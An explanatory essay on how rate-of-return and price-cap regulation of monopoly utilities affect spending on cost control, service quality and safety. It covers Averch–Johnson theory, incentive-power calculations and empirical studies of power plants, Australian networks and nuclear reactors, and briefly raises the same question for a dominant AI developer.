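# Rate-of-return and price-cap regulation: effects on service quality and safety spending in regulated monopolies

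## Background: how a monopoly's prices are regulated, and why quality needs its own rules

Rate-of-return regulation and price-cap regulation are the two main ways governments control what a monopoly may charge. Under rate-of-return regulation, a public body sets prices that cover the firm's costs plus a permitted profit on its investment. Under a price cap, prices follow a formula that stays fixed for several years, whatever the firm's costs turn out to be. Both methods regulate price, but they also affect how much the firm profits from other decisions, such as how many repair crews to keep on call and when to replace an old pipe.

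The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable general-purpose models, and one of them might come to dominate the market. Some of such a company's safety spending protects people who never buy its product, so it matters whether a regulator's payment rule would encourage or discourage that spending.

### Why some services have one supplier

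Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. The economist Paul Joskow gives the formal condition in a handbook chapter, *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (2007). If C is the cost of producing a given output, and several firms would split the total output Q into amounts q1, q2 and so on, then a natural monopoly exists when

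C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2) + … + C(qk)

A natural monopoly usually arises from a large fixed cost. Suppose a water network costs £10 million a year to keep in place, plus £50 for each connected household. One company serving 100,000 households spends £15 million, or £150 a household. Two companies that each lay their own pipes and serve half the households spend £25 million in total, or £250 a household. Joskow, following an earlier historian, credits John Stuart Mill with first using the term "natural monopoly" in 1848.

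Fixed costs alone would not keep rivals out if a newcomer could sell its equipment and leave whenever the venture failed. The economists Baumol, Panzar and Willig, whose work the essay *Economic Foundations* summarises, therefore emphasised sunk costs, which are spent on assets that the owner cannot move to another use. A buried water main, for example, can hardly be put to any other use. *Pipes and Wires* (2002), a study by the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending for Parliament, reported some 635,000 kilometres of mains and sewers in England and Wales, and around 760,000 kilometres of local electricity lines and cables. New technology allowed some rivals to build their own telephone networks, but there was no competition between networks in electricity, gas or water.

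A company in this position can charge far more than its costs. Competition law does little to prevent this, at least in the United States, where simply having monopoly power is legal. Governments have therefore either owned such companies, as Britain did from the late 1940s, or left them in private hands and controlled their prices.

### Rate-of-return regulation

The United States took the second course. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld a state law that set maximum prices for grain warehouses in Chicago, partly because the owners held a virtual monopoly. But when prices were set by statute, the legislature had to amend the law whenever costs changed. Cities tried setting prices in franchise contracts, which they could not easily change without the company's consent. Independent commissions eventually prevailed, both in the states and in Washington. These were standing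 bodies with their own engineers, accountants and economists, and they had powers to approve prices, inspect companies' books and set service standards.

A commission sets prices in a formal proceeding, the price review, which Americans call a rate case. It first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year, and then divides that sum among the various classes of customer. Leaving aside taxes and some minor items, the calculation is

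allowed revenue = opex + depreciation + (allowed return × asset base)

Opex is the running cost of the business, such as wages, fuel and materials. The asset base is the value of past investment that the company has not yet recovered from customers. Depreciation is the part of it that customers repay this year, and the allowed return is the percentage that the company may earn on the asset base. For example, a company might have just built a $500 million network with an expected life of 25 years, spend $40 million a year running it, and have an allowed return of 8%. Its first-year revenue would be $100 million, made up of $40 million for opex, $20 million for depreciation and a $40 million return. If it built nothing more, the asset base would fall to $480 million in the second year and revenue to $98.4 million.

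For decades the hard question was how to value the asset base. In a 1923 dissent, Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis proposed that regulators use what the company had prudently spent, less the depreciation already charged. This had become the main method by the end of the Second World War. Under it, if the allowed return equals the cost of capital (the return that investors require), the payments over the asset's life have a present value equal to the original outlay, so investors neither gain nor lose by building. Arguments about over-investment start from cases where the two rates differ. In *Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the Court held that regulators could use any formula, so long as the outcome let the company attract capital and compensate its investors for risk.

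Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission can refuse to count spending it finds unreasonable. Prices stay fixed until somebody, usually the company, asks for a new review, and in the meantime the company gains or loses as its costs change. Critics sometimes call the system a blank cheque, which Joskow considers a misconception. The method dominated American practice for most of the twentieth century. Every state used it for telephone companies before 1985, according to Sappington's *Price Regulation and Incentives* (2000).

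### The price cap

The British alternative came out of a dispute over how to regulate British Telecommunications (BT), the state telephone company. In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's government announced that it would sell BT and set up a regulator called Oftel. The Department of Industry wanted a maximum and a minimum rate of return, reassessed every five years. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, believed that American experience was evidence against any such scheme, and proposed a levy on profits that would shrink if BT beat an output target. The department asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to judge between the two proposals. Littlechild (2024) recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* that his draft of December 1982 recommended neither and went no further.

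In January 1983, with about a week left, he picked up a device that BT's own financial advisers had invented for a bond issue which the plan to sell the company had made unnecessary. BT was to have promised bondholders that its price rises would stay at least two percentage points below inflation, as measured by the Retail Price Index (RPI). Littlechild applied the same idea to a basket of services in which competition was not imminent, such as line rentals and local calls, and left the number open as X. Hence RPI−X. If p0 is this year's price and p1 next year's, then

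p1 = p0 (1 + RPI − X)

If the price is £100, inflation is 5% and X is 3%, next year's price is £102, a fall in real terms. The formula doesn't include the firm's costs or profit, so a firm that finds a cheaper way of working keeps the savings while the cap lasts.

The government published the report and accepted its approach on 7 February 1983, but took about 15 months to settle the value of X with BT. The Treasury wanted 3% to 5%, perhaps as much as 7.5%, while BT wanted zero, or 1% at most. They agreed on 3% only after extending the cap to long-distance calls, which were more profitable. The figure was set far more by bargaining than by measurement, and Littlechild himself had seen the first X as a political choice, a trade-off between lower telephone bills and a higher sale price for the Treasury.

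He had also meant the cap to be temporary. In his report, he described regulation as a means of "holding the fort" until competition came (quoted in Stern, 2014, *The British Utility Regulation Model*). Yet the government went on to cap the prices of British Gas in 1986, the main airports in 1987 and the regional water companies in 1989, even though nobody expected competing sewer networks to be built. Because the water companies had to invest heavily to meet new standards, their formula allowed prices to rise 3% to 7% a year faster than inflation for the first five years, depending on the company.

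A permanent cap needs periodic resetting, typically every five years, and the regulator must then examine costs. In the British review that took effect in 2000, for example, the regulator cut charges for electricity distribution (the local wires, as distinct from the national high-voltage grid) by 24% on average, which reset p0, and then required further cuts of 3% a year in real terms, which was the new X. To set these figures, a regulator must estimate opex, depreciation, an asset base and an allowed return, the same items that an American commission uses. By 2003 specialists were asking whether the two systems had become, in Stern's phrase, "opposite sides of the same coin". The phrase slightly overstates the similarity, because a cap runs for a period announced in advance and is based on expected costs. But Sappington argues that if caps last no longer than the usual gap between American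 rate cases, the incentives to cut costs may be much alike.

### What the regulator does not know

Whichever formula a regulator uses, the firm knows more about its costs than the regulator does. Joskow (2008) explains in *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks* that the regulator cannot fully observe the firm's circumstances or its managers' effort. An auditor can establish what a company spent but not what it needed to spend, since high costs may reflect difficult terrain or lax management, and the accounts look the same in either case. If the regulator fixes a price permanently, it must set the price high enough for a company with unavoidably high costs to survive, which gives a company with low costs a windfall. If the regulator instead reimburses whatever the company spends, there is no windfall, but managers have no reason to hold costs down.

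The MP Tim Eggar raised this problem in the Commons on 14 February 1983, within days of the report's publication. He objected that RPI−X assumed BT's existing level of efficiency was the right one, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament. A formula that starts from the current price includes the cost of the company's current waste, and X corrects for that only as well as the regulator can estimate it. Sometimes the company does not know how much it wastes either. A week earlier, the minister Kenneth Baker had told the House that BT's cost accounts were too poor to show whether its rural services made money (Hansard, 1983).

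Regulators narrow the gap with standard accounts, audits and comparisons between firms. These tools work less well for quality than for cost, because accounts show less about how carefully managers choose to do a job. The National Audit Office noted this difficulty with maintenance, where past records show how much a company spent but not whether it was enough.

### Why quality needs rules of its own

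In most markets a regulator could leave quality alone, because customers who dislike the service go elsewhere. The Water Industry Commission for Scotland, which regulates Scottish water charges, says an ordinary firm must respond to rivals and customers to survive, while a natural monopoly faces no such immediate threat. Even where governments have opened part of an industry to competition, customers still use the same pipes or wires. British households have been able to change their electricity supplier since 1999, but those that switch still rely on the same cable in the street and the same repair crew.

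Customers cannot easily buy a more reliable electricity supply than the house next door because, as Joskow points out, the company controls its local network by neighbourhood. The regulator therefore lacks the evidence that an ordinary market would provide about how much people value reliability. It has to choose a level for them, and the right level is not the highest attainable, because customers pay for every improvement and may value some at less than they cost.

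Neither formula contains a term for quality. Under a price cap, a company that neglects repairs saves money and charges the same, which is in effect a hidden price rise. More generally, Joskow notes that where better service costs more, any scheme that rewards only cost-cutting may also reward worse service. Rate-of-return regulation lets the company recover the cost of a repair crew but pays nothing extra when the crew arrives quickly. Littlechild judged the options for BT against five criteria, listed in *RPI-X, competition as a rivalrous discovery process, and customer engagement* (Littlechild 2014): protection against monopoly, efficiency and innovation, the burden of regulation, the promotion of competition, and the proceeds and prospects of the sale. Service quality was not a separate criterion, though it can be read into the first.

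Protection for quality has therefore usually come from separate rules. When an MP asked in 1983 whether rural telephone users would keep their service, Baker's answer relied on a legal duty to provide a universal service and on fees that rival networks would pay to BT, not on the price formula. Elsewhere, regulators have published performance figures or set targets with financial consequences. New York State fined its main telephone company $46.1 million in 1996 for missing service targets in its price-cap plan.

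### Everyday quality, asset health and catastrophic failure

"Quality" covers at least three different things, and evidence about one of them may reveal little about the others.

Everyday service quality is what customers notice in an ordinary year, such as power cuts and how long repairs take. Britain's electricity regulator measures it with two figures. Customer interruptions are the number of times customers lose power per 100 customers a year, and customer minutes lost are the average minutes without power per customer a year. If a network with 100 customers has one fault all year, which cuts off 50 of them for two hours, it records 50 customer interruptions and 60 customer minutes lost. The closest international measures are SAIFI and SAIDI. Faults are frequent enough for a regulator to use these figures to judge quality every year.

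Asset health is the condition of the pipes, lines and equipment. It can worsen for a long time before customers notice, because networks have an "underlying resilience", as the National Audit Office called it, and too little maintenance may take years to increase the number of interruptions. Some British water assets were already more than a century old at the time of its study. The study found that electricity interruptions had fallen since 1990 and found no evidence that the networks had deteriorated, although some companies thought recent price reviews had allowed too little investment to prevent deterioration. The fall in interruptions is good evidence about everyday service but much weaker evidence about asset health, because of this delay and because a company can restore power faster with better switching while its cables continue to age.

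Catastrophic failures are rarer still and do far more harm. After an explosion in September 1998 at a gas plant supplying Melbourne, all but essential users went without gas for two weeks, and the industry had to shut off and then restore supply to more than 1.3 million customers. The derailment at Hatfield in 2000 disrupted the whole British railway network. Such events can result from poor asset health, but also from a mistake in a well-maintained plant, and the victims may include people who were never the company's customers. A good record also reveals far less about the risk of a disaster than about the risk of power cuts. A company whose operations cause a disaster once in 50 years on average has about a 90% chance of getting through a five-year price cap without one. For a company twice as dangerous, the chance is still about 82%, so five years without a disaster do little to help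 a regulator tell the two apart.

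## Choosing a payment rule: rate of return, price cap or a mixture

A regulator can learn little about rare failures from a firm's record, so it matters what the firm gains or loses when it spends money to prevent them. The firm bears none of the cost of a new safety valve if customers repay every pound, and all of it if prices never change. The incentive power of a payment rule is the share of a cost saving or overrun that the firm keeps or bears. A regulator choosing between rate-of-return regulation, a price cap and a mixture is mainly choosing how large that share should be.

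### Measuring incentive power

Frontier Economics' *Developing Network Monopoly Price Controls* (2003), a consultants' report for the British energy regulator Ofgem, calculates the share from present values, that is, from what a series of future payments is worth today. Suppose a firm finds a way to cut its running costs by £1 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 7%, that is worth £14.3 million today. If prices stay fixed for five years and then fall to match costs, the firm keeps the first five years of savings, worth £4.1 million, so the incentive power is 29%. For a permanent saving in opex, with d as the discount rate and T as the number of years the firm keeps the saving,

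incentive power = 1 − 1/(1 + d)^T

Under a five-year cap, the firm keeps all of a saving while the cap lasts, but about 70% of the value of a permanent saving goes to customers. The share the firm keeps, called its incentive power, is 18% under a three-year cap and 49% under a ten-year cap. If the firm keeps only half of the saving for ten years, its incentive power is 25%.

### Why the best rule usually shares costs

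Joskow follows the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in starting from two extremes. Under a permanently fixed price, the firm keeps all of any saving, which encourages effort to cut costs but can leave it a windfall. Full cost recovery prevents the windfall but discourages that effort, because the firm keeps none of the saving.

An invented example shows how a mixture of rate-of-return and price-cap regulation can do better than either alone. A firm would spend either 100 or 110 a year if its managers made no effort to cut costs, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely. Cutting costs by e takes effort worth e²/20, so each further cut is harder than the last, and the price has to compensate the managers for that effort. They stop when saving one more pound would take effort worth more than their share of the saving. The regulator sets each rule so that a high-cost firm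 just breaks even.

| Share of savings the firm keeps | Cost cut | Price if costs are high | Price if costs are low | Average price | Excess profit of a low-cost firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 110 | 100 | 105 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 106.25 | 101.25 | 103.75 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 10 |

Customers pay the same on average under full cost recovery and a fixed price, and less when the firm keeps half of any cost savings. The best share depends on how much the regulator knows about the firm's underlying costs. If it knew them exactly, a fixed price would be best. If the two possible costs were 20 apart instead of 10, full cost recovery would be cheapest for customers.

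The example holds quality constant, as Laffont and Tirole's simplest case does. In practice, a firm that keeps more of its cost savings also has a stronger incentive to cut spending on service, so a regulator that cannot measure quality well has another reason not to fix the price completely.

Regulators usually share costs through earnings sharing. As Brown and Sappington describe it in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* (2023), the regulator sets prices much as under a cap, but the firm gives customers part of any earnings above one threshold and may recover part of any shortfall below another. If the upper threshold is a 10% return and the firm keeps half of the excess, a firm that earns 14% ends up with 12%. Brown and Sappington recommend a plain cap where the regulator can predict fairly well how far costs could fall and can credibly promise to tolerate unusually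 high or low profits. Otherwise, they think earnings sharing may be better. The promise is hard to keep because customers and politicians object to very large profits whatever the cause, and a regulator that gives in to them has in effect introduced earnings sharing without announcing it.

The idea is much older than RPI−X. Jamasb and Pollitt (2007), in *Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks*, trace it to a Sheffield gas company in 1855, whose "sliding scale" allowed higher dividends if prices fell. A modern version applies to the company that keeps supply and demand in balance on the high-voltage grid in England and Wales. At first the company passed its balancing costs on to customers, and according to Joskow they rose from about $75 million in 1990/91 to almost $400 million in 1993/94. A scheme introduced in 1994 made the company bear or keep part of any difference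 from a target, and by 1999/2000 the costs had fallen to about $25 million. This is a before-and-after comparison in a market only a few years old, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Even so, it suggests that bearing part of a cost can be enough to make a firm start controlling it.

### Letting the firm choose its rule

A regulator can do better still by letting the firm choose from a menu of contracts. In the example above, suppose the regulator offers a choice between full cost recovery and a fixed price of 96. A low-cost firm can cut its spending to 90 with effort worth 5, so it takes the fixed price and gains 1. A high-cost firm would lose 9 at that price, so it chooses cost recovery and charges 110. The average price is 103, lower than under any of the single rules in the table. The regulator doesn't know which kind of firm it faces when it writes the menu, but the firm reveals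 this by its choice.

Brown and Sappington explain the gain as a kind of insurance. A regulator that can offer only a cap has to make it lenient, in case the firm's costs turn out to be high. If the regulator can also offer cost recovery, it can set a tough cap without bankrupting the firm, because a firm that could not survive under the cap will choose cost recovery instead. But explicit menus are uncommon, although Ofgem used one for network investment in its 2004 review. Brown and Sappington suggest that menus are harder to design than a single plan, and that regulators may fear looking weak if the firm appears to choose its own regulation.

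### The Averch–Johnson result

Cost recovery has another possible effect, which arises from the return on the asset base. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modelled a monopoly that maximises profit while a regulator limits its rate of return. Let R be its revenue, K its capital, L its labour, w the wage and r the cost of capital. Its profit is

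profit = R − wL − rK

The regulator lets the firm earn at most s on each pound of capital after paying for labour:

R − wL ≤ sK

Suppose that s is above r but below what the firm would earn without regulation, the condition in the version of the proposition that Corey (1971) quotes. The firm then runs up against the limit, so R − wL equals sK. Putting this into the first equation gives

profit = (s − r)K

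Every extra pound of capital now adds s − r to the profit the firm may keep, while an extra pound of wages adds nothing. To find the mixture it will choose, let λ be the extra profit the firm would make if the regulator relaxed the limit by one pound; λ lies between 0 and 1. Maximising profit under the limit gives

MPK / MPL = [r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] / w

MPK and MPL are the extra output from one more unit of capital and of labour. A firm producing its output as cheaply as possible would set MPK/MPL equal to r/w. The regulated firm sets it lower, as if capital cost less than r, and so uses too much capital relative to labour for the output it produces. If s equals r, the firm earns no excess profit whatever it does, so it has no particular reason to prefer either input.

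The firm in this model uses all its equipment and keeps its staff busy, but a different mix of the two would have produced the same output at lower cost. It has no reason to own an idle machine, because it earns (s − r)K only if revenue is high enough to pay a return of s on everything it owns, and an idle machine brings in no revenue. It also hires workers only as long as they bring in at least their wages. Slack management and overpriced contracts come from low incentive power instead, and can occur even when s equals r.

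Gold-plating, which means spending on assets or quality beyond what customers value, also requires that the regulator let the firm raise its prices to pay for the project and that customers keep buying. Customers of a monopoly network often have little choice but to do so.

Averch and Johnson also assumed that regulators act on the rate of return on capital, as *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a 1987 Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, points out. Joskow thinks their theory ignores much of how regulation really works and has "little if any empirical support".

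### One project under different rules

A hypothetical project to make a network more reliable costs 100 and lasts 20 years, so depreciation is 5 a year. The cost of capital is 6%. The project costs the firm 11 in its first year (5 for depreciation and 6 for capital), and the annual cost falls to 5.3 by the last year as the asset base shrinks. Customers might value the improvement at 15 a year, in which case the firm should build it, or at 4 a year, in which case it should not. The table gives the firm's first-year gain or loss compared with not building.

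| Payment rule | Customers value it at 15 | Customers value it at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of return, 7% allowed | +1 | +1 |
| Rate of return, 5% allowed | −1 | −1 |
| Price cap | −11 | −11 |
| Price cap plus a payment equal to customer value | +4 | −7 |
| Rate of return, 7% allowed, plus the same payment | +16 | +5 |

With a 7% allowed return, the firm recovers 12 and gains 1 in either case. Over 20 years the gain has a present value of about 7. This gain also produces the Averch–Johnson bias. If a technician paid 8 a year could do the same job, the present value of the wages would be about 92, less than the 100 for the equipment, but the firm would prefer the equipment because it would only recover the wages, with no gain. With a 5% allowed return, the firm would rather build nothing, however much customers wanted it. The firm must also trust future regulators to let it recover its money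 over the 20 years. Brown and Sappington warn that once a firm has built a network, regulators face pressure to cut the prices they promised in return.

Under a price cap, the firm loses 11 in the first year and slightly less in each later year until the next review. The loss is the same even if the regulator foresaw the project and raised the cap to pay for it, because the firm would receive that money whether or not it built. At the review, the regulator may add the part of the cost not yet written off to the asset base. If so, a firm that intends to build anyway has a good reason to wait, because it bears about 44 of the 100 in present value if it builds at the start of a five-year cap, but only about 10 if it builds a year before the review.

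Only the cap with a quality payment leads the firm to build the good project and reject the bad one. Frontier Economics gives the general rule that if the payment for each unit of quality equals its value to society, the most profitable level of quality for the firm is also the efficient one. The payment is not enough by itself. In the last row of the table, customers also repay the cost of the project, and the firm builds both versions. The payment has to match the incentive power, so a firm that bears half of the cost should receive half of the value.

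All this requires the regulator to measure quality and put a price on it. Ofgem's *Developing network monopoly price controls* (2003), the regulator's own paper in the same review, accepts that incentives reward only what someone can measure. It relies on legal duties for the rest, including health and safety.

### Why the two systems converge

Few regulators apply either extreme. Rate-of-return regulation has some incentive power because prices stay fixed between reviews, a delay that economists call regulatory lag. If an American utility goes three years between rate cases, its incentive power for a permanent opex saving is 18%, compared with 29% under a five-year British cap. Those figures are closer to each other than to the extremes of 0% and 100%. Joskow describes a price cap as "a form of institutionalized regulatory lag". One difference is that an American utility can usually ask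 for a review when its costs rise and keep quiet when they fall, so it may keep savings for longer than it bears overruns.

Price caps lose much of their power to encourage cost cutting because regulators reset them based on costs. According to Ofgem figures reported by Jamasb and Pollitt, a British electricity network kept 27% of the present value of a saving made in the first year of a review period, but only 6% of an equal saving made in the last year. The formula given earlier produces both figures at a discount rate of 6.5% if the network keeps the first saving for five years and the second for one. Near the end of a period, a price cap therefore gave a network little more reason to cut costs than full cost recovery would have.

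Firms appear to let their costs run higher just before a price review. Jamasb and Pollitt cite research by Di Tella and Dyck on Chilean electricity distributors, whose costs fell over time but were about 1.4% above trend in the year before each review. The difference is small, but higher costs in that year led to higher prices for the whole of the next period. Ofgem addressed this problem by letting British networks keep each saving made from April 2003 for the same length of time, whenever they made it.

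That made the incentive equally strong in each year, but its strength still varied with the type of spending. Ofgem calculated that over five years a network would keep 100% of a one-off saving in opex but 38% of a one-off saving in capex, assuming a 7% discount rate and assets that last 40 years. A firm that replaces £1 of repairs with £1 of investment thus keeps the full pound it saves on repairs and bears 38p of the investment. A price cap can therefore favour capital too, even if the allowed return equals the cost of capital. Frontier Economics thought the imbalance might be smaller in practice, because most opex savings recur every year and the firm keeps 29% of those.

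Ofgem also found it difficult to tell whether a company had completed a project cheaply or postponed it, and let companies keep the savings in both cases. It warned that shareholders, not customers, would have to pay to repair any damage from under-investment. That threat deters companies only if the regulator later recognises the damage and its cause.

Price caps are also revised when circumstances change. Many plans contain "re-openers", which allow a regulator to revise prices early after a large event outside the firm's control. In Alberta, for example, the event must change the return on equity by at least 0.4 percentage points, according to Brown and Sappington. Less orderly revisions are common in developing countries. Jamasb and Pollitt cite J. Luis Guasch's finding that the parties to infrastructure concessions renegotiated significantly more often under price caps than under rate-of-return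 regulation, and that the new terms often moved towards rate-of-return regulation.

In 2024, Joskow called the choice between cost-of-service and incentive regulation a "false dichotomy". American regulators have never based their regulation of electricity distribution on a simple price cap alone. Their newer plans combine inflation formulas, profit sharing and performance targets with a full review of costs every three to five years. By one count, 39 states have at least one of these mechanisms, although only a handful have comprehensive plans like the British ones. Joskow regards the mechanisms as additions to cost-of-service regulation, not a replacement for it.

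The figures for incentive power support his view except for utilities with formula rates, an exception he largely concedes. These rates adjust prices to costs more or less automatically, so they come close to textbook cost recovery. For most other utilities, the name of the system is a poor guide to whether a safety project will be profitable. That depends on the allowed return, whether the project counts as opex or capex, and how soon the next review is due.

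## Judging whether rate-of-return regulation causes over-investment in reliability and safety

Critics often argue that rate-of-return regulation causes gold-plating, meaning that utilities build too much and customers pay for more reliability than they want. These are separate claims, because a utility may own more equipment than it needs without providing better service. Most of the statistical evidence is about how much capital utilities use, and very little of it measures reliability or safety.

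### The early tests

In the 1970s, several economists tested whether American electricity companies showed the capital bias that Averch and Johnson had predicted. Fowlie (2005), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, reports that Courville, Spann, and Hayashi and Trapani found support for the effect, while Boyes did not.

Three papers favour the theory and one goes against it, but the tests were weak, which helps justify Joskow's verdict that the theory has little if any empirical support. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, note that most of the work on this question has compared different firms, used data on single plants instead of whole companies, or relied on small samples. A company may own a lot of equipment per worker because its customers live far apart, and researchers comparing firms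 can easily mistake that for a response to regulation. The model also leaves out regulatory lag, which lets a utility profit from cutting its wage bill as well as from adding to its asset base.

### Pollution controls at power stations

A better comparison became possible in the late 1990s, when some American states ended rate-of-return regulation of power stations and others kept it. The reforming states usually made utilities sell their stations or move them to unregulated affiliates. The new owners sold electricity in a competitive wholesale market, and no regulator promised to repay their costs.

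*Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2010) used this split to study a programme to reduce nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. The programme covered 19 eastern states, 12 of which had passed laws to restructure their electricity industries. Coal plants had until May 2004 to comply by installing pollution controls, buying permits from other plants, or running less in the smog season. The most capital-intensive controls removed up to 90% of a unit's emissions and could cost more than $50 million. Fowlie estimated the capital and running costs of each option for each generating unit, and then modelled which one its managers chose. Deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned plants to choose the capital-intensive options.

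Averch and Johnson would predict this, but some deregulated owners may instead have invested too little. Regulators in the states that kept the old system had approved price rises to pay for the equipment, while deregulated owners could not be sure of recovering the money, and many had low credit ratings. Publicly owned plants also favoured capital, even though they had no shareholders to profit from a generous return, which supports the second explanation. Fowlie's comparison shows that the two groups chose differently, but not whether regulated plants invested too much or deregulated plants too little.

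The choice also affected people who were not customers. The programme capped total emissions, so a plant that installed equipment left more permits for others to use. Fowlie found that the differences in regulation shifted a larger share of the permitted pollution to states with worse air. The 2005 draft cites an estimate that moving 11 tons of emissions a day from North Carolina to Maryland for ten days could cause about one death. The most capital-intensive equipment cut an average unit's emissions by 12 tons a day. Rate-of-return regulation encouraged spending that protected the public, but much of it went to places where it did less good.

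Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, found a similar pattern for sulphur. A coal plant could meet the sulphur rules by buying permits, burning low-sulphur coal, or installing a "scrubber", which cleans the exhaust gases and costs roughly a third as much as a new coal plant. Cicala compared generating units whose owners had sold or transferred them with similar units nearby that remained regulated, excluding those that already had scrubbers. Only 3 of roughly 200 deregulated units installed a scrubber within six years of deregulation. By 2009, the end of the period, the deregulated units were still about half as likely as the regulated ones to have a scrubber, and they had switched to low-sulphur coal more often. Earlier studies of scrubbers, done while every utility was still regulated, had mixed results.

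### Paying too much for coal

Cicala's better-known result, on fuel, shows why high costs are not always a sign of capital bias. Deregulated plants paid about 12% less for coal than comparable regulated plants, but no less for gas. Regulators can check what a plant pays for gas against a public market price. Coal varies in quality, and plants buy much of it through confidential contracts, so a regulator has trouble telling whether a company could have paid less. About 90% of the saving came from plants that had not switched to low-sulphur coal, so little of it came from switching coal to avoid installing scrubbers.

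Other economists dispute the size of the saving. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) reproduced the 12% figure in a comment also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, then applied statistical methods that give less weight to extreme cases. This lowered the estimate to between 3% and 5%, and they could not rule out an effect of zero. Seven Illinois plants owned by Commonwealth Edison accounted for the difference. Their coal had initially cost several times as much as any other plant's, and about two-thirds of the fall in its price came before deregulation, largely because the company had renegotiated a contract in 1992.

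In a 2021 reply, again titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, Cicala accepts that plants with unusually high costs strongly influence the average. But he cites documents to argue that these plants were locked into expensive contracts and obtained market prices only after deregulation. He also reports that both coal and gas plants cut what they paid for fuel by as much as they had been overpaying relative to their neighbours. The two sides partly agree, because Han and colleagues also think that some plants with bad contracts gained from deregulation. The typical plant may have had little to save. Han and colleagues' comment does not address the scrubber result, which is still more relevant to gold-plating.

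### Allowed returns and the growth of assets

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested the incentive more directly by asking whether utilities own more assets when regulators allow them a higher return. They used rate cases for American electricity and gas companies from 1980 to 2022. They studied the allowed return on equity, the part that goes to shareholders, rather than the overall return. Equity typically provides about half of a utility's funds, so an extra percentage point on equity adds about half a point to the overall return.

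They first estimated what shareholders required, using a standard financial formula:

required return = risk-free rate + (beta × market risk premium)

Beta measures how closely a company's shares move with the stock market, and the market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. Estimates vary widely across reasonable choices for these numbers, but most show that regulators allowed returns between one and five percentage points higher than investors required over the past three decades. This gap arose partly because utilities choose when to ask for a new review. Allowed returns rose quickly when interest rates rose but fell slowly when rates fell, and the gap was about 0.14 points wider for each extra year between reviews.

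*Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) then compares each company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all utilities. This removes the effect of fixed differences between companies, such as how far apart their customers live. In this latest version, an extra percentage point of return on equity is associated with 2% to 4% more capital assets. A utility with $10 billion of assets would therefore own an extra $200 million to $400 million. The 2025 version breaks down the effect for electricity companies as follows.

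| Effect of one more percentage point on equity | Assets | Annual running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole electricity business | +3.6% | −0.9% (not significant) |
| Distribution | +3.1% | +4.7% |
| Transmission | +3.5% (not significant) | +3.6% (not significant) |
| Generation | +11.0% (not significant) | −1.5% (not significant) |

For the business as a whole, assets grew and running costs did not, as Averch and Johnson's theory predicts. The distribution figures fit the theory less well. If companies were replacing workers with equipment, running costs should have fallen as assets rose, but both rose. The paper suggests that the new equipment itself needed staff and maintenance. If so, a generous return made the distribution network bigger without making it much more capital-intensive.

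The study doesn't show whether the extra assets were wasteful. Some utilities may have bought existing equipment from other firms. The cause could also run the other way, if regulators offered higher returns to get more investment. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also point out that other problems, such as the difficulty of getting permits, discourage utilities from investing. A higher return might then bring a company that builds too little closer to the right amount. They did not test whether customers of companies with higher returns had fewer power cuts.

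The authors' central estimate is that excess returns cost customers $7.2 billion a year. Most of that, $6.2 billion, came from the return itself and would have arisen without any extra investment. The remaining $1 billion came from utilities owning more assets.

### When the government orders more reliability

In Australia, customers paid for more reliability than they wanted, but the main cause was legal standards. After widespread power cuts in Queensland in early 2004, an official inquiry concluded that the state's distribution companies had invested too little. Queensland then adopted stricter planning standards that required important parts of the network to keep working if any single major component failed. New South Wales put similar requirements into its companies' licences in 2005 and revised them in 2007. Companies in both states then invested heavily, partly to meet these standards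 and partly to replace old equipment and prepare for growth in peak demand that mostly did not happen.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, reported in 2013 that average electricity prices had risen by about 70% in real terms between mid-2007 and the end of 2012. It identified network costs as the main cause in most states. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the electricity market, found in a 2012 review that New South Wales could relax its distribution standards and save customers more than the additional power cuts would cost them.

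Suppose the standard requires a spare transformer that costs A$100 million and prevents power cuts worth A$2 million a year to customers. The company has to install it whether its allowed return is 6% or 9%. The higher return adds A$3 million to customers' bills in the first year and gives the company less reason to object to the standard or look for a cheaper way to meet it. The state governments also had little reason to object, because they owned the networks and received their dividends. A different payment rule could have made the transformer cheaper for customers, but only a change in the standard could have made it unnecessary.

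### Nuclear safety after rate-of-return regulation

If rate-of-return regulation made companies spend more on safety, removing it should have made them less safe. American nuclear power provides a test because utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies after the reforms of the late 1990s. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

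*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that remained under price regulation, and found that safety improved after the sales. The measures included unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. The estimates are imprecise because safety incidents are rare. They are still notable because other research found that the reactors also produced much more electricity after the sales, which might have created more opportunities for incidents.

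In an article about the study, Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A reactor costs little to run once built, so each day of operation is very profitable. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If the owner earns $25 per megawatt-hour after running costs, a month-long shutdown for a safety problem costs $18 million in lost profit, plus repairs. A utility that could recover its costs from customers had less reason to worry about a shutdown.

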